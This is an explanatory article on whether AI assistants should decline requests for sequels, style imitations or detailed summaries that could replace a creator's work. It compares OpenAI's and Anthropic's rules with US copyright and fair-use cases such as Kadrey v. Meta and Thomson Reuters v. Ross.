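# Should AI assistants decline outputs that substitute for a specific creator's work?

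## The three kinds of request and the ideas needed to judge them

People ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to write letters and computer code. They also ask for text that resembles a particular creator's work, such as a sequel to a novel, a poem in a known poet's style, or a summary of a new book. People may use some of these outputs instead of the original, and the creator then loses a reader or a sale. The companies that build assistants have to decide whether their products should supply such outputs in full, supply only part of them, or decline.

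### Three requests

In a continuation request, a fan might ask for the next volume of George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the fantasy series behind the television programme *Game of Thrones*. Martin planned seven books and has been promising the sixth, *The Winds of Winter*, for two decades, according to Coleman's *Will George RR Martin ever finish writing 'The Winds of Winter'?* (2025). The fifth came out in July 2011, and readers were still waiting for the sixth when SlashFilm revised its guide to the book, Stone's *Winds Of Winter* (2025), on 30 November 2026. BGR's *George R.R. Martin May Never Finish A Song Of Ice And Fire* reports that a fan named Liam Swayne used ChatGPT in 2023 to write both outstanding volumes. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the software engineer Zack Thoutt had earlier trained a neural network on all 5,376 pages of the existing five books to produce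 a sixth. A continuation like this uses Martin's characters, their world and the plot lines he left open, but it need not copy any of his sentences.

Another user wants a short story in the manner of Ben Lerner, a living American novelist. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) made a similar request, asking GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to do an impression of Lerner. It wrote a paragraph of looping, self-doubting prose and offered a longer one closer to his novels *10:04* or *The Topeka School*. Style imitation copies a writer's manner, including sentence structure, favourite subjects and the narrator's way of hedging, but need not use any person or event from the writer's books.

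The third user names a new non-fiction book and asks for a summary of every chapter, "so I don't have to buy it". The assistant would be taking the book's content, that is, its claims, its evidence and perhaps the order of its argument. Many people read non-fiction for those things, so the summary may leave them little reason to read the book. A plot summary of a novel leaves out more of what its readers want.

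If an assistant prints a chapter verbatim, a program can find the match by comparing the two texts, and the reader has something as good as the original. A machine-written sequel, a Lerner pastiche or a paraphrased summary doesn't copy word for word, so the same program may find no match. These outputs also replace the original only in part, and how far they do depends on what the reader wanted from the original.

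Some users routinely ask AI assistants for fiction that borrows someone else's characters. Gupta and colleagues examined 573,453 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, which volunteers had allowed the Allen Institute for AI to publish. About 34% contained a request for fiction, and 49% of those asked for fan fiction, meaning stories that use existing characters or worlds. But 2% of the people who asked for fiction account for over 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user lowers the share of fiction from 34% to 7.1%. The volunteers came through a free site popular with programmers, so they may not resemble the public, and fan fiction includes far more than missing sequels.

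### Substitutes and complements

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge known for bringing economics into law, distinguished copies that complement the original from copies that substitute for it. He did so in *Ty, Inc. v. Publications International Ltd* (Posner, 2002), a dispute over books that pictured the stuffed toys called Beanie Babies. His example was nails, which complement hammers and substitute for pegs, so when nails get cheaper, people buy more hammers and fewer pegs. A book review that quotes a few passages is a complement because it helps people find books worth buying, and publishers want such reviews. A review that quoted the whole book would be a substitute because people could read it instead of buying the book.

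The price test also applies to assistants, which have made custom summaries and sequels almost free. If demand for the originals falls as a result, the summaries and sequels are substitutes; if it rises, they are complements. A harsh review also lowers sales, but by convincing people that the book is bad, not by taking its place. Posner called this a negative complement. So a drop in sales shows substitution only if readers used the new work in place of the original.

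Whether a summary substitutes for the original can depend on its length and detail. Posner discussed an earlier case about a book on the television series *Twin Peaks*. The book retold every turn of the plot in the first eight episodes, in the original order. The court in that case treated the book as an abridgment, and Posner classed its summaries as substitutes for the scripts. A one-paragraph plot summary in a television listing would not have been a substitute.

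The same summary of a book can lose the author some sales and gain others, depending on who reads it. A consultant who needs the book's argument by Monday, and would have bought the book, may find the summary enough. A student who had never heard of the author may get interested in chapter four and buy a copy. A third reader would not buy the book with or without the summary. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the summary, and it stops 80 of them from buying the book and leads 30 others to buy it. The author loses 50 sales overall. For an obscure book, the figures might be 10 and 60, and the author would gain 50. But the assistant usually cannot tell which kind of reader it is talking to. The user who writes "so that I need not buy it" has given an unusually clear sign, though even that user may never have meant to pay.

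*Utility Copyright and Fair Use after Warhol (2023)* bases a theory of copyright's limits on these concepts. It starts from the premise that the best scope for copyright minimises the sum of two losses. Weak protection gives people less reason to create, and that loss builds up over time. Protection also keeps people from using work that already exists, which is a loss at any given moment. A rule about when assistants should decline involves the same trade-off, since each refusal withholds something from a present reader and may protect some future book.

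### One creator or a whole market

Something that helps creators in general can hurt one of them. Posner remarked that honest reviews benefit copyright owners as a group, though not the owners of the worst books. An output can also hurt one author without affecting the others. If a machine-written *Winds of Winter* reduces anyone's sales, Martin and his publishers bear most of the loss.

Other losses are spread across many authors. Landes and Posner, in an economic model of copyright, assumed that any given book has good but imperfect substitutes. A reader who cannot get Martin's sixth volume may buy another long fantasy, so every new novel takes a few sales from older ones. Market dilution is this ordinary competition at a much larger scale, when so many competing works arrive that earnings per work fall, whether or not any of them copies a given book. Suppose, again with invented figures,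 that readers spend $10 million a year on a genre with 1,000 titles, so the average title earns $10,000. If 3,000 more titles arrive and spending stays the same, the average falls to $2,500. Refusing requests that name an author does almost nothing to prevent this, because the user can leave the name out and ask for a long fantasy about feuding noble houses. Style imitation involves both kinds of loss, because it trades on one author's name and also adds another competing book to the market.

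A creator may also feel hurt when no sale is at stake. Gupta and colleagues describe a fan-fiction writer who had posted an instalment of a long story every two weeks for years. In April 2025 she complained that a devoted reader had been feeding each chapter into ChatGPT to read a version of the next one while waiting for hers. She wrote that "it hurt my chest." The reader had not stopped following her story, and fan writers normally post their work for free, so lost income can hardly explain the hurt. People disagree about whether this kind of hurt gives an assistant a reason to decline.

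### Three ideas from copyright law

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves the underlying ideas and facts free for everyone. GovInfo's *Subject matter of copyright*, the official text of section 102 of the US statute, excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system" from protection. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, an instruction that judges in the western states can give juries, puts the rule more plainly: "Only the expression of an idea or fact can be copyrighted." The rule affects the three requests differently. The findings in a non-fiction book are facts and ideas, and a novelist's general manner looks more like an idea than text. Characters and a detailed plot come closer to expression. To decide whether a new work has taken too much, US courts ask whether it is substantially similar to the protected parts of the old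 one. In October 2025, Publishers Weekly reported, Judge Sidney Stein allowed authors to pursue such a claim over ChatGPT's summary of a Martin novel and its outlines for sequels.

The copyright owner also controls derivative works, which the statute defines as works "based upon one or more preexisting works", including translations, film versions, abridgments and condensations. This right covers markets the owner has not entered yet. Posner conceded that a photograph of a Beanie Baby does not replace the toy, but the toymaker might one day want to sell photographs, and an unlicensed seller would take some of those sales. The same reasoning applies to an unwritten sequel. Martin cannot lose sales of *The Winds of Winter* today, but a rival version could still take sales in a market that the law reserves for him. The right does not extend to a collectors' guide to toys, which Posner compared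 to a guide to Parisian restaurants because neither recasts or adapts what it describes. Still, a work that complements the original can infringe. Another appeals court ruled against a book of *Seinfeld* trivia, though nobody would have read it in place of watching the show. Posner found part of that court's reasoning very dubious.

Fair use is a defence for someone who has copied protected expression without a licence. Judges weigh four factors:

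1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or educational;
2. the nature of the original work;
3. how much of the original the copier took, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect on the original's potential market or value.

The distinction between substitutes and complements enters the law through the fourth fair use factor. Posner thought the first two factors nearly empty and stressed that the list is a set of considerations with no formula for combining them, so two careful judges can disagree about the same summary. The defence is needed only when an output would otherwise infringe copyright, and an output that takes only ideas or only style does not.

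### How an assistant's behaviour is set

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns Martin's plots or Lerner's cadences. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to answer some requests differently from others. The developer may describe the intended behaviour in a model specification. OpenAI most recently revised its specification, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, likens the Model Spec to the written constitution Anthropic uses to guide its models.

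A specification describes how a company wants its models to behave, but the models don't always follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. Training can lag behind a new rule or teach something that conflicts with it, and it can't cover every situation that users invent. An assistant may therefore refuse a harmless parody that the rules allow, or write a sequel that they forbid.

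The company that runs a product can add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation starts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Some rules are hard, meaning neither developers nor users can lift them. Others are defaults, which hold until someone with the authority changes them. For example, a publisher might build a drafting tool for its own novelists, with a system prompt stating that each user owns the series they are writing. That statement could override a default against writing sequels, but not a hard rule. Products may also have monitoring and other checks outside the model, so a user whose request is refused may not know which part of the product refused it.

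An assistant sees little beyond the conversation, and this limits every rule it might follow. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, what they intend or how the output will be used. An assistant cannot check whether the person asking for a summary owns the book, or whether a pastiche of Lerner will be used in a classroom or sold under a false name.

### Three views

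Some people think an assistant should decline to produce anything that would replace a purchase of a creator's work, because creators depend on those purchases to keep working. Others think it should decline any output that wrongs the creator, such as an ending to a story the author still plans to finish, even if no one would have paid for the original. A third group thinks an assistant should help unless the output is an unlawful copy, because users benefit from the help and copyright law already sets the limits of a creator's control.

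## What the leading assistants are now told to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules about creators' work, but neither has fully adopted any of these three views. Both have clear rules on copying. For example, their assistants should not print the lyrics of a recent song. They give much less guidance on sequels, style and very detailed summaries, so an assistant mostly has to work from a general instruction in those cases.

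### OpenAI's sentence on creators

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 says the assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" and do so "while striving to be helpful to users" (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI gives this sentence root authority, the highest of five levels and the same one it gives the ban on instructions for making chemical weapons. That makes it a hard rule, so a publisher with a drafting tool for its own novelists can't switch it off. The publisher may not need to, because a novelist who continues her own series violates nobody's rights.

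OpenAI illustrates the rule with two requests. In one, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song. In the approved answer, the assistant declines to give the full lyrics and offers an analysis of the song's main themes, while the answer that OpenAI marks as a violation starts with the first verse. In the other, a user sends a link to a 2020 news article about COVID and asks to see it. In the approved answer, the assistant declines to bypass the paywall, then asks what the user wants to know about the time when the pandemic was first declared.

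The two offers differ in how well they replace the original. An analysis of a song's themes doesn't replace the song, so the songwriter loses little. But a reader who wanted a few facts about early 2020 may get all of them from the assistant and never pay the newspaper. OpenAI's example of respect for creators therefore allows the assistant to provide a substitute, as long as it doesn't reproduce the article itself. Copyright law makes a similar distinction, since it doesn't protect facts.

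Both examples concern text that already exists, but Martin hasn't published *The Winds of Winter*, so an assistant has no published text to withhold. The rule doesn't mention sequels, style or summaries, and its wording can support more than one answer. Someone who thinks a machine-written ending wrongs Martin could cite the requirement to respect "creators" and "their work" as well as their legal rights, while someone who objects only to unlawful copies could cite the words about rights and helpfulness.

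OpenAI's rules still disallow content when it is disguised, for example by being written backwards, in cipher or in another language. A French translation of the lyrics would presumably break the rule. It is less clear whether a close paraphrase of a whole book counts as a disguised copy or a new text. A separate instruction requires the assistant to follow applicable law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. That would rule out a sequel that infringes copyright, but it doesn't help the assistant decide whether a given sequel infringes.

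### Later versions of the Model Spec

The rule on creators goes back to the first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that draft, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, shows that OpenAI was already using the lyrics and the paywalled article as examples. It also records a broader aim, that the assistant should consider benefits and harms to many groups, including content creators. The general principles at the front of the October 2025 version still include minimising harm but don't single out creators.

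OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The updates cover topics such as mental health, teenage users and assistants that act on a user's behalf, but none of the descriptions mentions creators or copyright. The September 2025 update affected the rule indirectly. OpenAI renamed the top level of authority and placed it above the company's own system messages to clarify which parts of the Spec nobody can override.

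In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. The order of authority is essentially the same. He noticed that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of law when it explains the purpose of root rules. If that emphasis affects how a model reads the sentence on creators, it favours the narrower reading, which concerns legal rights.

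Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The lyrics and the paywalled article are older examples with the same weakness. A model could handle both correctly and still get the level of detail in a book summary wrong.

### When the user supplies the text

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise or otherwise transform material that the user has put into the conversation, even if it would normally have to withhold the result. The output must come from what the user supplied, and the assistant may not use a title or a link to fetch disallowed content from elsewhere.

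OpenAI's exception for transforming text that users supply very probably covers copyrighted work. OpenAI lists its rule on creators under "restricted content", one of the two categories that the exception covers, and it tells the assistant to assume that users have the rights and permissions to provide what they paste in. However, neither of OpenAI's examples involves a novel or a song. One is translating a question about buying cannabis into German, and the other is converting a school's alumni directory into a spreadsheet.

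Two requests for the same summary can therefore fall under different instructions. The assistant should summarise a chapter that the user pastes in, but if the user only names the book, the exception doesn't apply and the assistant has to rely on the sentence about respecting creators.

OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that a user who already has the content gains little power to do harm when the assistant transforms it. This argument is fairly strong for lost sales, because a person who can paste in a whole book has usually already bought it. It is weaker when the copy is pirated, or when someone borrows a book and posts the summary for thousands of others. OpenAI leaves that kind of misuse to checks outside the model.

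If a user pasted in all five of Martin's novels and asked for a sixth, the result would not be a transformation, because a sequel needs new events. OpenAI also bars the assistant from inferring "missing parts" of a user's disallowed content, but that applies to a missing ending only if the ending is itself disallowed, which the rule on creators leaves open.

OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour forbids the assistant to question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. When the intention is unclear and nothing else forbids the answer, the assistant should normally assume the best and help. If the same approach applies to creators' work, the assistant shouldn't demand to know whether a user owns the book. A user who volunteers "so I don't have to buy it" is saying they want to save money, which is legal.

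### The harm factors in Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic published that constitution in January 2026. It includes helping someone violate intellectual property rights in a list of things that Claude should not do. For cases that need judgement, it gives factors for weighing a possible harm:

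- the probability that the answer leads to harm at all;
- its counterfactual impact, meaning how much difference the answer makes given what would happen without it;
- the severity of the harm;
- its breadth, or how many people it affects;
- whether Claude is the proximate cause, or someone else does the harm later with Claude's help;
- whether the person affected has consented.

If a user asks Claude to summarise every chapter of a new history book, the possible harm is a lost sale, and its probability depends on whether the user would have bought the book. Counterfactual impact is low if several free summaries are already online, and much higher if the book came out yesterday. One lost royalty is not a severe harm. Breadth is harder to judge, because one summary costs the author at most one sale, but Claude may give similar summaries to thousands of users. Claude would also be the proximate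 cause, since the summary takes the place of the book, and the author has probably not consented to that.

A story in the style of Ben Lerner is a different case. If the user reads it once and forgets it, it's hard to identify any harm beyond Lerner's possible dislike of it. If the user sells it under Lerner's name, the harm is more serious, but the user is the one who directly causes it. A private sequel to Martin's novels would also probably cause little loss, and the objection to it depends more on his lack of consent. That objection matters less to someone who cares mainly about sales than to someone who thinks the story's ending belongs to Martin.

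Anthropic gives no formula for combining the factors. But refusing also has drawbacks, and according to the constitution an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, so Claude can't decline a harmless pastiche simply because it is unsure.

### The ban on lyrics in Claude's system prompt

Anthropic's instructions for its consumer apps are much blunter. The programmer Simon Willison, who tracks changes in Claude's published system prompts, reported on 2 September that the prompt for a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, had gained a long passage forbidding it to copy out lyrics, poetry or extracts from books and articles, or even a small part of them (Willison 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). The ban also covers a chorus, a song's last lines and a melody written out note by note.

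Anthropic evidently expected users to try to get around the ban, so once Claude has declined, it must keep declining narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation, and offer to describe or analyse the work. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, so Claude can recite a Keats ode. But it must rely on its own knowledge of the publication date, whatever the user claims, and decline if it is unsure. The cut-off is slightly cautious, because works published in 1929 and 1930 had also entered the US public domain by the time Anthropic wrote the rule.

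Claude's prompt is also stricter than the Model Spec about text that the user supplies. The ban applies even when a user pastes in lines one at a time and says the song is their own, so Claude could refuse to repeat a well-known song to the person who wrote it. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's assistant should assume that the user has the necessary rights.

The ban applies whether or not the output would substitute for the original work. A critic who wants to quote one line in a review would be refused, just like someone who wants the whole song for free, although publishers generally welcome reviews that quote a little. People who think these rules are too strict could start with the critic's case.

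Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence. News had broken only days earlier that the music publishers Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics. The connection is his inference, but it would explain why the passage begins with songs and discusses them in such detail.

### The blue hedgehog

In the same prompt, Anthropic forbids Claude to reproduce a specific artwork, book cover, poster or logo when it draws pictures by writing code. Claude also may not draw a known character at all. Anthropic says "a character is protected on its own", so a new pose, colour or scene doesn't make the picture original.

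In the example that accompanies the rule, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast, because their son "loves that little guy". The parent never names the character. Claude is supposed to judge what the details would produce together in the finished picture, which here is Sonic, the video game character. In the model answer, Claude says in one sentence that Sonic can't go on the banner, without explaining which details identified him, and then supplies a banner with an axolotl on a skateboard instead.

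Anthropic deliberately chose an unrelated animal, because a green hedgehog in different shoes might still look like Sonic, and the prompt rules out substituting details that still add up to the same recognisable image. Willison tried the request himself and got the skateboarding axolotl, though he thought the drawing was "not very good".

The original banner probably wouldn't have cost anyone a sale. The parent might have bought official party decorations or drawn a hedgehog by hand. The banner might even have made the boy keener on the games. The rule doesn't require Claude to consider any of this, and it treats a banner for one party the same as a design that somebody plans to print on T-shirts. It is based on a view of who owns the character and makes little use of the constitution's harm factors.

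The ban on characters, as Willison quotes it, covers drawings, and the ban on text covers reproducing existing words, so neither applies to a new prose story about Sonic. Yet if a character is protected on its own, it isn't clear that the protection stops at pictures. A year earlier, Anthropic's October 2025 system prompts for two other models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, described Claude as "happy to write creative content involving fictional characters", without distinguishing the user's own characters from other people's. The prompts had no rule on lyrics, but they did steer Claude away from writing about real, named public figures. That restriction is more relevant to a story in which Ben Lerner appears as a character than to one that only sounds like him.

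### Summaries, and the limits of a system prompt

When Claude declines to reproduce a text, its standard offer is to describe or analyse it, which leads towards summaries. The September prompt addresses their length only through a general instruction to give a high-level summary when someone asks for an explanation, unless they specifically request an in-depth one. A request for every chapter in detail meets that exception.

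Claude may also follow rules on summaries that Anthropic hasn't published. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its rule for ending conversations, its reply described several other blocks of instructions, including guidelines for web search and citation, that depend on which features are switched on. A model's description of its instructions is weaker evidence than the text itself, but Willison accepted that important parts remain unpublished.

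The published rules also apply only to the Claude website and mobile apps. Anthropic stated in 2025 that its system prompt updates don't apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. Another company's novel-writing tool based on Claude would therefore not get the ban on lyrics from these prompts, and its behaviour would depend on Claude's training and the company's own system prompt. Anthropic can also change its prompts quickly. It revised the one for Haiku 4.5 in January 2026 without releasing a new model, whereas OpenAI's sentence on creators has been in the Model Spec since the first draft.

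### Named artists in image, video and music generators

Companies whose tools generate pictures and music have more often made rules about names. When OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, it blocked requests for the style of an individual living artist but allowed the broader styles of studios. Users soon turned family photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder and the director most closely associated with its look, is alive, but users could get something close to his style by naming the studio.

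Copyright generally protects neither an individual artist's style nor a studio's, so it doesn't explain the distinction. OpenAI may have reasoned that an individual painter has more to lose than a company, or that a studio's style belongs to no one person. Neither argument fits Ghibli very well. OpenAI also treated pictures differently from prose, since GPT-5 readily wrote a paragraph in the style of Lerner, also a living artist.

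OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, released in September 2025, could at first depict well-known characters unless their owners had opted out. Within days, the company promised owners more control, closer to an opt-in system. Under such a system, an assistant fulfills a request only if the character's owner has consented. It can check consent against a list more easily than it can estimate how many sales the owner would lose.

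The music generator Suno has blocked performers' names in prompts. That stops the most direct request, but a user can still describe a performer's genre, decade and kind of voice. Claude's hedgehog rule is stricter in this respect, because a description that clearly identifies a character counts as naming it.

The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic by type of request. "General rule" means that no instruction was written for that type of request, so the assistant has to interpret a broad one.

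| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics of a recent song | Refusal | Refusal in the Claude apps, even for one line |
| Sequel or missing ending, in prose | General rule: respect creators and their rights | General rule: weigh the harm factors |
| Prose in a living author's style | General rule | General rule |
| Detailed summary of a book the user names | General rule | General rule |
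| Summary of text the user pastes in | Help, under the exception for supplied text | General rule |
| Picture of a known character | General rule | Refusal in the Claude apps, with an unrelated design instead |
| Picture in a living artist's style | Refusal in the 2025 image generator, which allowed studio styles | General rule; the Claude apps refuse copies of specific artworks |

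## The view that assistants should decline what would replace a sale

A novelist's income comes mainly from royalties and from advances, which publishers pay because they expect a book to sell. Some people want assistants to protect that income, so they judge an output by whether it would cost the creator a sale. Their argument has four steps:

1. Creators depend on people buying their work, and fewer could afford to keep creating if those purchases fell.
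2. An output that satisfies the same want as a book can remove the reason to buy the book.
3. An assistant can repeat that output for anyone who asks, in seconds and at almost no cost.
4. An assistant should therefore decline when its output is likely to replace a purchase.

To apply this view, an assistant needs a way to tell which outputs meet the same demand as the original. Posner offered one in *Ty v. Publications International* (2002) when he distinguished substitutes from complements. An assistant that followed him would write reviews, reading-group questions and study guides, since these usually lead people to the book. It would decline to retell every chapter of a new history for someone who would otherwise buy it. The number of copied words wouldn't matter, so even a paraphrase could fail the test. In some cases the test is more lenient than a ban on copying. A critic could quote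 a line from a song, and anyone could have a full summary of a book that has been out of print for forty years, since second-hand sales earn the author nothing.

A single answer costs an author very little, so the argument depends heavily on scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that a historian earns $3 a copy and that 50,000 people ask an assistant for a full summary of her new book. If 6% of them would otherwise have bought it and another 2% buy it because of the summary, she loses a net 2,000 sales, or $6,000, which averages 12 cents per conversation. Users have little reason to care about 12 cents, and no single purchase decides whether she can afford to write another book. But the company behind the assistant sets one rule for all 50,000 conversations, so it can take the whole $6,000 into account, which would also benefit readers who want her next book.

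US judges reason similarly about the fourth fair use factor. They consider the harm that would follow if the copier's conduct became widespread, as Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). A popular assistant's conduct is already widespread because so many people use it.

### Direct substitution, indirect substitution and dilution

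A gardening book can lose sales to an assistant in several ways. In direct substitution, the output replaces one identifiable work, as when a user asks for everything in the book, chapter by chapter, and then doesn't buy it. Substitution is indirect when a user asks how to look after a small garden and gets a forty-page guide that draws on no single title but may replace a book the user would have bought, perhaps this one. If thousands of such guides go on sale, the result is market dilution.

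Chhabria took the words "direct" and "indirect" from an article by the copyright scholar Matthew Sag, and he used "indirect substitution" and "market dilution" for the same harm. Direct and indirect substitution are worth separating when deciding what an assistant should do, because it can recognise a request for one book's contents but can't tell how many gardening guides are already on sale.

Chhabria used direct substitution to mean outputs that reproduce a book or come close enough to infringe its copyright. A test based on sales would cover more, including a thorough summary of a book's facts that could leave the reader with no reason to buy it. Such a summary may not infringe copyright, though courts are still working that out.

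### How Chhabria reasoned in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books without permission. Meta had downloaded the books from shadow libraries, which offer free copies regardless of copyright. Judge Vince Chhabria considered three ways Meta's actions might have damaged the market for the books.

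Llama could hardly give readers the books themselves. Even when Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract memorised text, it produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. By comparison, another court had accepted Google's book search even though its users could see scattered snippets adding up to as much as 16% of a book.

The authors suing Meta relied mainly on the licence fees it could have paid them for training. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular. Anyone who copies without a licence deprives the owner of a fee for that copying, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the owner would win this factor every time.

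He found the dilution argument far more promising, although the authors had barely made it. A model that has learned from books can help people produce endless competing books in a fraction of the usual time. If someone buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one, he reasoned, that "indirect substitution is still substitution." Like Posner, he didn't count sales lost to harsh criticism.

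Chhabria expected AI-generated books to hurt some authors more than others. He thought they probably wouldn't hurt Agatha Christie's sales but might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* might keep its readers while less famous biographies of Lyndon Johnson lost theirs. News articles and gardening books seemed especially vulnerable, because their readers mostly want clear and accurate information. Novel readers also care about tone and characters, and perhaps about whether a person wrote the book. Even so, he thought the typical romance or spy novel could lose much of its market.

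Courts had seldom needed to consider this kind of harm, because an ordinary case compares one original with one later work, and a single competing work that isn't a copy takes few sales from the original. Chhabria thought language models were different because one product could generate millions of competing works.

### Why Meta still won

The authors hadn't mentioned dilution in their complaint and offered no figures to support it. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on sales of their books in the period shortly after the release of Llama 3. To rule for the authors, Chhabria would have had to make a chain of inferences:

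- Llama could write competing books, and people would use it to do so.
- Readers would buy those books instead of human-written ones.
- The plaintiffs' own books would be among those that lost sales.
- Training on copyrighted books had made Llama meaningfully better at writing the competitors.

He wouldn't infer all this without evidence, though he called harm to book sales possible and "even likely". His decision covered only these thirteen authors, and he stressed that they lost because they made the wrong arguments. His remarks on dilution are therefore dicta, comments that the result didn't depend on and that other judges may ignore.

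Someone who wants an assistant to decline a request because of lost sales has to make nearly all of the same inferences. They are easier to make for a chapter-by-chapter summary of a new book than for a spy story that resembles no particular book, because with the summary one need only suppose that some readers will take a free version instead of paying. Chhabria accepted that kind of inference for an online library that gave away identical copies of books, because the loss there was obvious. The inference is weaker for a summary, which isn't an identical copy, but it has fewer steps than the inference about dilution.

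The US Copyright Office had endorsed dilution a month before the ruling. In a pre-publication report on AI training, released in May 2025, it interpreted the fourth factor as covering any effect on a work's potential market. The office warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute the market for the kinds of work on which a model had trained, but conceded that the legal question was new. The office advises Congress, and judges don't have to follow its reports. In its summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the office more cautiously describes indirect substitution as "potentially cognizable", meaning that a court might be able to count it.

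### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

A federal appeals court has since ruled against a company that openly set out to replace a rival's product. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) gave the Third Circuit's decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on 29 September. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the legal points in judges' opinions. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine to answer lawyers' questions in plain language. Its contractor prepared about 25,000 training memos and used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions in them.

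ROSS ran advertisements comparing its service with Westlaw and charged similar prices. Its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute, and some law firms did switch. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and upheld a lower court's ruling that copyright protected 2,243 headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use.

ROSS's search engine showed customers passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and never showed them Westlaw's headnotes. ROSS could therefore take customers from Westlaw with outputs that contained none of Westlaw's protected text. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that the court found the fourth fair use factor favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. He reports that the court also found that the two products served the same ultimate purpose,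 helping researchers find relevant law.

ROSS infringed by copying headnotes to train its system. The ruling doesn't make competition itself unlawful. According to Brinsa, the court pointed out that ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions. If it had, it could still have advertised against Westlaw and won over the same law firms. Thomson Reuters would have lost just as many customers but would have had no copyright claim over the headnotes.

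The court also notes that ROSS's system was not generative and produced no new text. Lawyers still expect the court's reasoning to come up in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright owners, welcomed the decision in Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, an authors' group that favours broad fair use, accused the court of doing "a disservice to fair use" in the subtitle of its response, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

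The AI Coalition for Data Integrity had argued in a brief in the same case that ROSS caused harm through direct substitution, loss of licensing income and market dilution. The facts in the opinion fit direct substitution best, because identifiable customers left one named product for another. We can infer much less from them about what happens when thousands of new novels compete with one another.

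### The briefs in the OpenAI litigation

The dispute over dilution has moved to New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a group of copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. George R. R. Martin, the novelist Jodi Picoult and the *New York Times* are among the plaintiffs. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that outside groups and individuals have filed 56 briefs, with 29 supporting the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither. At least 44 of them discuss dilution. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed one of the briefs.

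The Association of American Publishers warned that its members could lose income and visibility to a flood of AI-generated books "built on the backs of their own works", according to Kang. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre fiction writers would worry more about losing Amazon sales as the company's models improved. The prediction shows that someone at OpenAI foresaw substitution, but it isn't evidence of how much has happened.

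The Copyright Alliance also filed in support of the plaintiffs. Its section on market harm starts with licensing and cites deals such as the one between the *New York Times* and Amazon. A working market for licences may help the plaintiffs in court, even though Chhabria thought the argument circular. But it offers little guidance to an assistant, because the fee that went unpaid was for training, and no author receives that fee if the assistant refuses to write a fantasy story.

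In a brief that Kang quotes, Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition" and argues that the fourth factor covers substitutes for protected expression, not new works that seek the same readers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, gave the example of *Bridgerton*, Julia Quinn's series of historical romances. If readers choose AI-assisted romances that copy nothing from the series, copyright law gives Quinn no right to keep those books off the market. In a brief in another case, EFF (2026) argued that copyright exists to restrain infringement, not creative competition.

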